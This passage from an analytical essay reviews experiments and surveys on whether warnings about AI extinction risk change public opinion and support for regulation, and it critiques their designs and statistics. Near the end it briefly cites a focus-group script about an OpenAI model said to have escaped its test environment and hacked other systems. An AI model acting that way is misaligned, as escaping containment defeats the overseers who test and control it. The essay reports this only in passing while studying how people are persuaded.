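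A rise of 13 to 15 points from a single article or video is still large, but several of the items recommended the policy as well as describing the danger. CNBC's video was titled "Here's why A.I. needs a six-month pause", and the survey then asked viewers whether they wanted a six-month pause. The CNBC and CNN items, the only two with a pause in their titles, also produced the most yes answers, at 54% each for a pause by the labs. Viewers and readers who said yes may have come to fear extinction and concluded that a pause was necessary, or they may have agreed with a professor's recommendation. The design can't separate the two, so it provides little evidence about whether a warning alone leads people to support a rule.

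The post also reports that people became more likely to vote in a referendum on the pause. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rose by 1.5 points after the CNN item and Yudkowsky's article, but by only 0.1 after the Fox article. Because the question was about turnout, people who decided to vote against the pause would also have raised the average.

### Counting the rises and ignoring the falls

Vasco Grilo, a reader of the first study, objected to how it scored the extinction estimates. The scoring treated a fall as "no effect", which hides any harm a message does, and counted a tiny rise as much as a huge one.

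Suppose 90 people each think that the chance of extinction from AI is roughly 20%. They have no exact figure in mind, so whenever a survey asks, they answer 10%, 20% or 30% at random. Between the two questions they read an article that has no effect on them whatsoever. On average, their answers come out like this:

| | Second answer: 10% | Second answer: 20% | Second answer: 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
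| **First answer: 10%** | 10 people, same | 10 people, rise | 10 people, rise |
| **First answer: 20%** | 10 people, fall | 10 people, same | 10 people, rise |
| **First answer: 30%** | 10 people, fall | 10 people, fall | 10 people, same |

In a hypothetical test, 90 people estimate the risk of extinction from AI before and after reading an article. Thirty raise their estimate, thirty lower it and thirty repeat it, and the average is 20% both times. A researcher who counts the rises and scores the falls as "no effect" would report that the article raised awareness in a third of its readers. More data would not fix this, because random answers always produce some rises and the method never subtracts the falls.

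Real answers are also noisy. The Observatory has since acknowledged, in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, that some of its participants don't take every question seriously and that some answers contradict each other. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* gives an idea of how much answers vary. The group asked Americans for the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, showed them one of eleven short arguments, and asked again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average increase was about 1.3 percentage points, so counting only the people who raised their estimate would have overstated the arguments' effect. People who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number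 twice.

Barten replied to Grilo that the full paper also compared average estimates. Rises and falls cancel out in an average, so the move from 13.5% to 20.3% is better evidence than any count of people whose estimates rose. The ranking indicator also holds up fairly well against this criticism. Only about 7% of participants named AI before they saw anything, so very few could have dropped it afterwards. If people were answering at random, roughly as many would add AI to their list as drop it, so random answers could explain only a small part of the 40% whose awareness rose, and something about the articles and videos also made people name AI.

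### What a comparison group would remove

Persuasion may not explain the change in answers. A person who has just read that AI could wipe out humanity has AI in mind when asked to list causes of extinction, whether or not the article convinced them. A demand effect is also possible, because asking people the same question before and after an article is a strong hint that their answer should change.

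A comparison group helps with much of this. Researchers randomly assign some participants to read about an unrelated subject, ask everyone the same questions, and subtract the comparison group's change from the change among people who read the warning. This removes random drift and the effect of answering twice. It doesn't fully remove demand effects, because the warning hints at an expected answer about AI more strongly than an article about gardening does. Researchers can reduce these effects by repeating the questions days later in a survey that doesn't mention the article. Neither of the Observatory's studies had a comparison group or a follow-up, though later experiments on AI warnings used randomised groups.

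As a partial substitute, AI Impacts included a dummy among its eleven arguments. It had the same introduction as the others but claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The dummy was the third worst at raising people's estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. People will evidently rate something as a compelling argument for extinction even when it doesn't argue for extinction, which is a reason to be careful with any study that relies on such ratings.

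In a similar pilot study, Noah Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk, then asked how the text had changed their views. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The four texts didn't differ significantly in their effects. The study had no control group that read an unrelated text, and 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. Wilson took the results to confirm that public opinion on AI risk is easy to shift. It seems at least as likely that people tend to say yes out of politeness when asked whether a text affected them, since most participants in the AI Impacts poll gave the same probability before and after.

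### A talk at Harvard

The most careful before-and-after test was done at a public lecture in March 2026. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the anonymous answers of 89 people who completed a poll both before and after the event.

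Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but the ranges around the middle of the scale are 20 points wide, so the median could not have risen by a small amount. Of the 89 respondents, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Random answering would very rarely produce such an uneven split between increases and decreases.

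The size of the change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity, by own account | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up. People who knew the arguments had probably already taken them into account. The fall among experts comes from two people and may be due to chance. Still, it fits with a much longer exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which experts and skilled forecasters debated existential risks for months. According to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few of them changed their minds, although they could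 earn money by persuading others.

Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Before the talk, 93% of his audience already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, and 96% agreed afterwards. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title may be readier than most to accept its argument. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and also that people may have felt pressure to report a higher estimate after the talk, even anonymously. Forty people answered the first poll but not the second. If some of them left because the talk hadn't convinced them, the true change was smaller than 6 points.

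If newcomers do change their minds most, the articles that worked in the Observatory's early tests would probably change fewer minds today. Almost everybody was new to the risk in December 2022, but by August 2026 about a third of the group's American respondents were already aware of it.

### When the other side replies

At Harvard, a moderator raised the counterarguments and Soares could answer each one. A debate in June 2023 gave the sceptics equal time. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the audience moved 3 points towards the sceptics. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, by Karl von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, reports that the voting system broke down and the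 organisers had to collect the final votes by email. The change, from 67% in favour before to 64% after, could easily be noise from people who didn't reply. The vote showed no gain for the warning, although 92% of the audience had said they were willing to change their minds.

AI Impacts found the same effect by accident. In its first, small poll, it printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Forty people is a tiny sample, but the reversal is a problem for campaigners because their audience will also hear from LeCun. A test in which people read only one article probably overstates the article's effect in a public debate.

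### How long the effect lasts

Georgiadis didn't measure how long the effects lasted, but wrote that "previous research", which he left unnamed, had found that about half of such effects persist. The Existential Risk Observatory had claimed in an earlier post that 15% to 20% of readers change their opinion after reading an opinion article, and that about half of those changes last.

The figures probably come from *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018), which reports an experiment with closely matching results. The researchers randomly assigned 3,571 people to read one of five opinion articles or none. According to the NZ Herald, 50% of people who read nothing agreed with the writer's view, compared with 65% to 70% of those who had just read the article. Ten days later the gap had shrunk by about half, and it changed little between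 then and day 30. A later set of corrections, *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, does not change the conclusions.

So the claim has a respectable basis, but the Observatory stretched it. The articles argued for libertarian positions on American policy, such as a flat tax and changes to veterans' health care. None was about AI or asked readers to accept that humanity might die out, and "over time" meant a month. The half that persisted was also half of an effect measured against a comparison group, which removed much of the noise. The Observatory's rise of 6.8 points may partly reflect politeness and having just read about AI, and there is no reason to expect half of that part to last.

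More recent evidence suggests that persuasion fades much further after the first month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed an issue with an AI system or a human persuader. Researchers contacted 2,782 of them again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect on their attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Articles may have a different rate of decay from conversations. But if all of the Observatory's 6.8 points had been genuine and had faded as the AI's effect did, about one point would have remained after ten months. Campaigners can repeat their warnings, but none of these studies tested whether the effects of repeated warnings add up.

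## Randomised experiments on wording and emotion

Random assignment removes much of the doubt that before-and-after tests leave. When a researcher lets chance decide who reads a warning and who doesn't, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including their politics, the news they saw that week and how carelessly they fill in surveys. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the warning caused the difference. Researchers can also randomly assign people to different warnings to find out which works better.

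### Fear and hope

A master's student at Oxford ran the experiment that most closely matches the choice campaigners face. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI risk or to join a control group that read none of them. All three articles explained that AI is advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the dangers, the hope article emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

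Participants then rated the existential risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised these ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. In the control group, 2% gave the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. Readers of the fear article were only a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low. The gap of seven percentage points in highest ratings has a margin of error of about four points if the four groups were about the same size, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

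The fear article also raised support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles raised support, compared with the control group, for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support for the agency was highest among those who read the hope article, but the differences among the three articles were small enough to be due to chance.

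An automated summary posted under the results nevertheless overstates them by claiming that hope creates more support for regulation. The experiment showed only that people who read any of the articles supported regulation more than people who read none. Hope may still have an advantage, since with about 300 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a difference smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. It could easily have missed an advantage as large as the one Tannenbaum and colleagues found for efficacy statements.

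It makes some sense that fear would matter more to support for a pause than to support for a regulator. A pause means going without new AI for a while, and people may accept that only if they are quite frightened. With a regulator they would give up less, and Americans are used to having one for medicines. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

### Whether people need to believe that a rule would work

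The student also used mediation analysis to look for the reasons behind these effects. This method tests whether an article changes an opinion by first changing something else, such as how afraid the reader feels. Participants had reported their emotions, how credible they found the article and how effective they thought regulation would be. Fear seemed to drive the rise in perceived risk, although the fear article lost some of its effect because readers found it less credible. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to want it, and this belief and the article's credibility seemed to account for part of the hope article's effect. People who felt more fear were also more supportive of both regulation and the pause, while people who felt more hope were less supportive of the pause.

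This is roughly what fear-appeal theory predicts, and the student concluded that showing people that regulation would work seems to matter even more than frightening them. But the experiment randomised only which article people read, not how they felt or what they believed about regulators. People who trust the government may both expect a regulator to work and want one, so belief in regulation could go with support for it even among readers of the same article, without the article having changed either. People who already want a regulator may also be more inclined to say that it would work. To test the student's conclusion, a researcher would have to choose readers at random to see evidence that regulators succeed, for instance in aviation, and withhold it from the rest.

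Otto Barten also pointed out that each emotion had only one article, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The student replied that this was why the survey asked people which emotions they felt. That helps a little, but it relies on the same mediation analysis. The student acknowledged that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, that the statistical methods were difficult to choose, and that all the work had to be done in one summer. The advice to campaigners was correspondingly modest, to be clear about which effect they want from a message.

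*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a survey without an experiment, found something similar. It mapped how people's attitudes to AI relate to one another, and found that support for legal regulation was linked mainly to whether people judged policy to be adequate, and had little direct connection with political ideology. But these findings are also correlations, and judging whether policy is adequate isn't quite the same as expecting a new rule to work.

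An experiment on other subjects gives better evidence that feelings alone aren't enough to change policy attitudes. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI system about their own lives in a future where a distant policy risk had come true. The risks concerned either science funding or satellite cybersecurity. Compared with people who wrote about something unrelated, participants felt closer to the risk by 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations in the two domains. Their policy attitudes moved by 0.67 standard deviations on satellites but by only 0.10 on science funding, too little to distinguish from zero. Making a risk feel closer therefore doesn't reliably change what people want the government to do, and a campaigner who makes extinction feel personal can't assume that support for a treaty will follow.

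### How much reaches the policy question

The Oxford experiment measured opinions about risk and about rules, but not in a way that made the two directly comparable. A team at Georgia State University came closer to doing that in May 2024, with a sample of 3,165 Americans matched to the census. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, some read a parallel article on its risks, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

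The article on risks lowered people's expectations of how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and their quality of life by 0.80 points. It raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, about a quarter as much. The article on benefits raised expectations by 0.40 points but did not reduce support for regulation. The team reports identical pairs of effects (+0.24 and −0.67) for two other questions, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks and whether people support its further development, so one pair may be a copying error.

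The article on risks raised agreement by 0.31 points that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI. But it also reduced people's trust in science to solve problems by 0.22 points, which should interest campaigners who rely on scientists as messengers.

There are two reasons for caution about the figure for regulation. First, the article described pupils who no longer learn to write, unfeeling robots and more surveillance, so the experiment tested bad news about AI in general, not a warning of extinction. Second, the team removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so its hasty participants stayed in unless they failed a separate attention check. This left the groups slightly less similar than random assignment had made them. It matters less when comparing the two articles, since the same filter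 applied to both.

An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, shows that a single sentence of warning may have little effect. Some participants read that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and could mean the end of humanity. Afterwards, 55% of them supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who had read no message and 59% who had read that AI could solve many of the world's problems. Adding pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference. The warning was about as long as the Center for AI Safety's statement, but it had no famous signatories, and participants read it before ChatGPT had made AI familiar.

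Optimistic messages about AI can reduce support for regulating it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The negative messages raised support for regulation, while the positive ones lowered it and raised support for AI subsidies. The messenger made little difference. This somewhat weakens the Existential Risk Observatory's suggestion that trust in the outlet explained why some of its articles did better than others, although people may react differently to a messenger on the environment than to one on extinction.

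### The distraction argument

Critics often object that extinction warnings distract from harms that AI already causes. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. Marleen Stikker gave a similar reason for refusing to sign the Dutch petition. The argument is that people have limited attention, so stories about extinction leave less of it for biased algorithms, disinformation and lost jobs. On this view, the stories do damage even if their authors mean well, because those harms are real now and extinction is speculative. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies.

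Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw people's attention away from the harms AI is already causing. Between February and June 2024 they ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total, all in the US except for 1,500 in the UK. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten all of these in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. A control group saw no headlines.

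The two political scientists had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. So many tests would produce some significant results by chance, so they also calculated results that correct for this. The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remain statistically significant after the correction.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
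|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six numbers in the lower three rows are positive, whereas they should be negative if extinction stories distracted people. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which only just missed significance after the correction. Study 3 repeated the question with a larger sample and found no fall. Its margin of error of about 0.3 points either way rules out a drop near 0.42 in that sample, but not a very small one. The title's claim that the stories "do not distract" is therefore a little stronger than the data support. In the University of Zurich's *Current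 AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

Participants in every group remained more worried about immediate harms. They thought AI was more capable of causing these than of causing a catastrophe, and more likely to do so within ten years. This fits with the message ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which extinction came last. But participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they did occur, about the same as that of immediate harms. Few people can think that human extinction would be no worse than job losses, so participants probably used the scale to express something vaguer, such as how seriously they take each subject. The one negative result came from the same question, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on it either.

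The experiments can't show what happens when attention is scarce. Participants could worry about extinction and disinformation at once, but a newspaper has only one front page, a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation that pays for research on one danger has less money for the other. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to believe the distraction argument, has said he was wrong, and he distinguishes between what individuals worry about and what happens in politics. He thinks the distraction hasn't happened in politics either, because since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, people concerned with present harms and people concerned with catastrophe have often benefited from each other's work. This is an informed judgement, but nobody has tested it by following news coverage or hearings over time.

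### Actions, and effects after months

Most of these experiments measured only opinions. The Oxford student asked about intentions, and people who had read the fear or hope article were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. Whether they did is unknown. Hoes and Gilardi went further in their first study by giving participants a petition for responsible AI development to sign. In the second, they also asked about support for AI policies. Petition signing and policy support matter more to campaigners than perceived capability does, but the main text of Hoes and Gilardi's paper gives no results for either.

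Evidence on whether persuasion still affects people's actions months later has to come from outside the subject of AI risk. In one experiment with 2,888 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, either an AI system or a professional canvasser tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while a control group had no such conversation. When researchers offered them a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect. The sum was tiny and donating to charity is different from supporting regulation, but a conversation with a professional canvasser is a stronger intervention than five headlines. If the effect of warnings about AI fades similarly, campaigners should ask for a signature or a letter to a representative straight away, while the reader is still concerned.

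### Experts, counterarguments and a real incident

The AI Impacts survey, with about 570 people in four polls, was less rigorous than the others, but only it tested which arguments for the risk people find persuasive. The arguments that raised risk estimates most were about familiar human processes going out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or changes coming too fast. Arguments about AI as a new, more capable species raised estimates less. The main poll had roughly 45 people per argument, so the exact order is unreliable.

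The argument from expert opinion came last, even though campaigners use it often. One reader of the results suggested that it would have sounded reassuring to many participants. They read that experts give substantial credence, for example 5%, to human extinction, but before seeing any argument they had put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 24% on average, with a median of 11%. If this explanation is right, a campaigner who quotes a survey of AI researchers to a worried audience could make that audience less worried.

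Appeals to experts can work when they report agreement instead of a low estimate of the risk. In the two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for beneficial AI. Experts agree much less about extinction, however.

The reversal that AI Impacts saw when it printed counterarguments came from comparing separate polls rather than randomly assigned groups, so other differences between the polls may have contributed. It would be easy to run an experiment that randomly assigns people to read the argument alone, the argument with the objection, or the argument with the objection and a reply. The reply matters because campaigners in a real debate can answer objections. The Georgia State team also names competing messages as a subject for future research.

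Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that accounts of actual events may persuade people who aren't persuaded by experts' warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei do. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced the three executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and participants found catastrophic risk much more plausible. But participants weren't randomly assigned to the scripts, and the second script also differed in other ways, including an open admission that the subject sounds like Hollywood. Engagious also found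 that participants supported six specific rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and that conservatives preferred the specific rules to "more regulation" in general.

### Which rules people prefer

If people judge rules partly on their details, campaigners can gain support by changing the proposal as well as the warning. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) measured how such details affect support with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal. In December 2025, 14,239 survey respondents in seven countries each compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Every proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety, came from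 either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

A proposal's aim made the biggest difference. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation 44% of the time. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but by only about three points each. If these effects add up, a government-made international safety rule would win about 59% of its comparisons. Participants also tended to pick whichever proposal came first, by 56% to 44%, as large an effect as safety had. This doesn't distort the results, because every feature appeared equally often in each position, but it suggests that many people had no strong views about who should write the rules or whether they should be national or international. Even proposals with the less popular features received average ratings above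 the middle of the scale, so most people would accept some regulation in nearly any form.

The averages conceal differences between countries that matter a good deal for a treaty.

| Country | Aim of the rule | Who develops it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| China | Leaning towards safety, not significant | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
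| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty needs the US and China above all, the two countries where making a rule international doesn't make it more popular. Across the whole sample, the preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI at work or in policing. This helps the treaty a little, because it would ideally cover military models. Highly educated, high-income respondents in managerial or professional jobs cared less than others about putting safety before innovation. Lawmakers mostly come from this group, so they may be harder to win over than their voters.

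People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. Campaigns that frighten people about AI might therefore increase demand for safety rules, but this finding doesn't show that they would, because Lundgren and Tallberg measured these perceptions and didn't change them. Cautious people may both see more risk in AI and want stricter rules for everything.

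The proposals were also simpler than any real one. None included a pause, an inspection or a penalty, and none described what people would have to give up for safety beyond some unspecified innovation. The word "international" also left open which countries would have to comply, which may be the important part for Americans. Some of the conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would restrain China if the US restrained itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

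## Message rankings and people's reasons for disagreeing

Maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) ranks messages much as a conjoint experiment ranks the features of a rule. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues used it to find which warnings about AI would be most likely to make Americans act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They recruited 1,063 people through five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

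The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Weapons came in the middle. Respondents more often picked the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. The paper's abstract ranks it last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

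### How choices become scores

The simplest MaxDiff score takes the number of times people picked a message as most compelling, subtracts the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divides by the number of times they saw it. Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages:

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
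| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
| Weapons | 20 | 25 | −0.05 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

In the real study, each person saw each message about three times, so each message appeared roughly 3,500 times in total, which is enough to rank the 18 messages quite precisely. MaxDiff also forces people to choose between messages, which avoids a common problem with ratings, where many people call everything very important.

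However, forced choice only measures how persuasive the messages are relative to one another. Every question adds one point and takes one away, so the scores in the table add up to zero, and some messages must score below zero even if all of them are persuasive. For example, if 10% of people would sign a petition without reading anything, and the four messages raised this to 30%, 28%, 26% and 24%, the extinction message would come last despite more than doubling the number of signatures. It would also come last if it had no effect. Its score might then be lower, but the scores don't show the point at which a message stops working.

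An average can also hide a committed minority. If none of 100 people had picked the extinction message as most compelling and 40 had picked it as least compelling, its score would still be −0.40. But ten people in a hundred who prefer it would matter a great deal to a protest group that needs a few thousand volunteers, and much less to a politician who needs a majority.

### Why extinction might come last

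Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings face three psychological barriers. Two of these are that people avoid thoughts about death, which pooled research on fear appeals supports only weakly, and that they underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month will be 4,096 times as large after a year, but most people guess far lower, even when they are well educated and know about the bias. The usual argument for extinction risk relies on AI that keeps improving itself, so this bias can make scenarios based on that argument feel unrealistic.

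The remaining barrier is that people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The team uses this to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected the public so strongly. Many viewers remembered the Second World War, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

The team admits that it borrowed these ideas from other fields and has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Its own results only partly fit them. If thoughts of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly too. Messages about children perhaps should have as well, since people in the focus groups kept bringing up two teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Personal relevance doesn't explain everything either. People over 65, most of whom have presumably retired, were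 among those who responded most strongly to messages about jobs, and people without children ranked the children theme second. Being able to picture the harm happening to somebody seems to be enough.

An experiment with stories supports this. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia rated their concern before and after reading one story about AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those about statistics, apparently because they were more vivid. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only hypothetical one, as the others came from news reports. A danger that hasn't happened yet can therefore feel real to people, although one poisoned person is much easier to picture than the end of humanity.

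### What last place leaves open

Experiments with a control group suggest that warnings of catastrophe do have an effect. In the Oxford student's experiment, every article about catastrophic AI risk raised support for a federal regulator compared with reading no article. Even a small effect would make the message worth using if no other message suited the campaign's purpose better.

MaxDiff also relies on people knowing what would move them to act, and they can be wrong. AI Impacts participants similarly praised the dummy argument about music but were hardly moved by it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people in their focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore produce fewer letters to politicians than one would expect from its score.

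Three messages are also a very small sample of a whole theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which was about zero without it. Unlucky wording could have hurt existential risk in the same way. If all six themes were equally good and differed only by luck in the wording, existential risk would still come last one time in six. A fairer test would use messages written by campaigners who believe in the direct warning.

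Campaigners could avoid most of these problems by measuring what people do instead of what they say in surveys. LSE describes a field trial that researchers ran with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They showed randomly chosen adverts to more than 350,000 Facebook users around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. The adverts invited people to register interest in a local talk, so the researchers could count registrations.

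### Other message tests

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, wanted to measure action as well as opinion. Its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the majorities who worry about AI and the few who join a campaign. The group planned to present a different AI harm to each of several randomly assigned groups, then count how many people signed a petition or joined a campaign. It ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology entrepreneur. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

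This is stronger evidence against leading with extinction than the American ranking. People were randomly assigned what to read, they had something real to sign, and a different team wrote the material, so unlucky wording is no longer a convincing explanation. But this index is also relative, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that extinction produced a seventh as many signatures as the environment did. The essay doesn't give the number of signatures for each harm or a comparison with people who read nothing.

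The two studies' results are much less consistent on which message should replace extinction risk. In the British study, the environment ranked far above jobs, but the American study did not test an environmental message. Environmental arguments may well work in the US too, since Brodeur and colleagues found that negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulating AI.

In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Campaigners should be careful about acting on this, because people already inclined to act may have been angrier. A study of 24,785 Change.org petitions, reported in PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*, found that outrage helped petitions spread on social media but didn't always persuade people to sign.

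The extinction theme does better in ratings than in forced choices, since people can rank a danger low and still worry about it. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey in which the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were the top three concerns, followed by jobs. Superintelligence still averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as did every other concern except the possibility that AI systems might suffer.

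In Engagious's focus groups, the more successful script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, then to catastrophe, and finally to specific rules. Engagious had expected the present problems to make the talk of catastrophe credible, but they weren't enough without the real OpenAI incident. It didn't test the same script in a different order, so it's unclear whether opening with present problems helped.

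### From everyday harms to wider rules

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to mobilise people on everyday harms first, without forgetting about extinction. They expect the pressure from many separate concerns to add up to what they call "policy demand". Their model is environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. Public anger over chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same institutions against catastrophic risks.

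The team also suggests starting with two groups it identified in its five-country survey, both of which take part in politics more than most people. The Tech-Positive Urbanites use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs. The World Guardians are older and better off, and worry more about future generations. Together the groups include an estimated 51 million people.

In the Travis M. study, people who worried about one AI harm tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Some of this may reflect people's habit of choosing high or low numbers throughout a survey. The six rules that were popular in the Engagious groups, whatever people thought about catastrophe, are more encouraging. They include government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies,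 all of which could apply to the most capable models.

But none of the six is a pause or a treaty, and support won on everyday harms may not extend to either. Regulators need different tests to check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm than to check whether a model can escape human control. Parents who get an age limit may also be satisfied with it. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their strategy could stall at parental controls and content warnings, which would calm the public without giving governments any new ability to deal with larger risks.

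The precedents are mixed. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab describes how campaigners against facial recognition won bans in some American cities but never joined with other groups in a wider demand. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a more hopeful case, the British campaign that followed the death of the teenager Molly Russell. That campaign contributed to the Online Safety Act, a broad law that the government later extended to AI chatbots. But the extension covered harm to users, which the law already addressed. The essay calls the step from such laws to rules for the most advanced AI its least proven claim.

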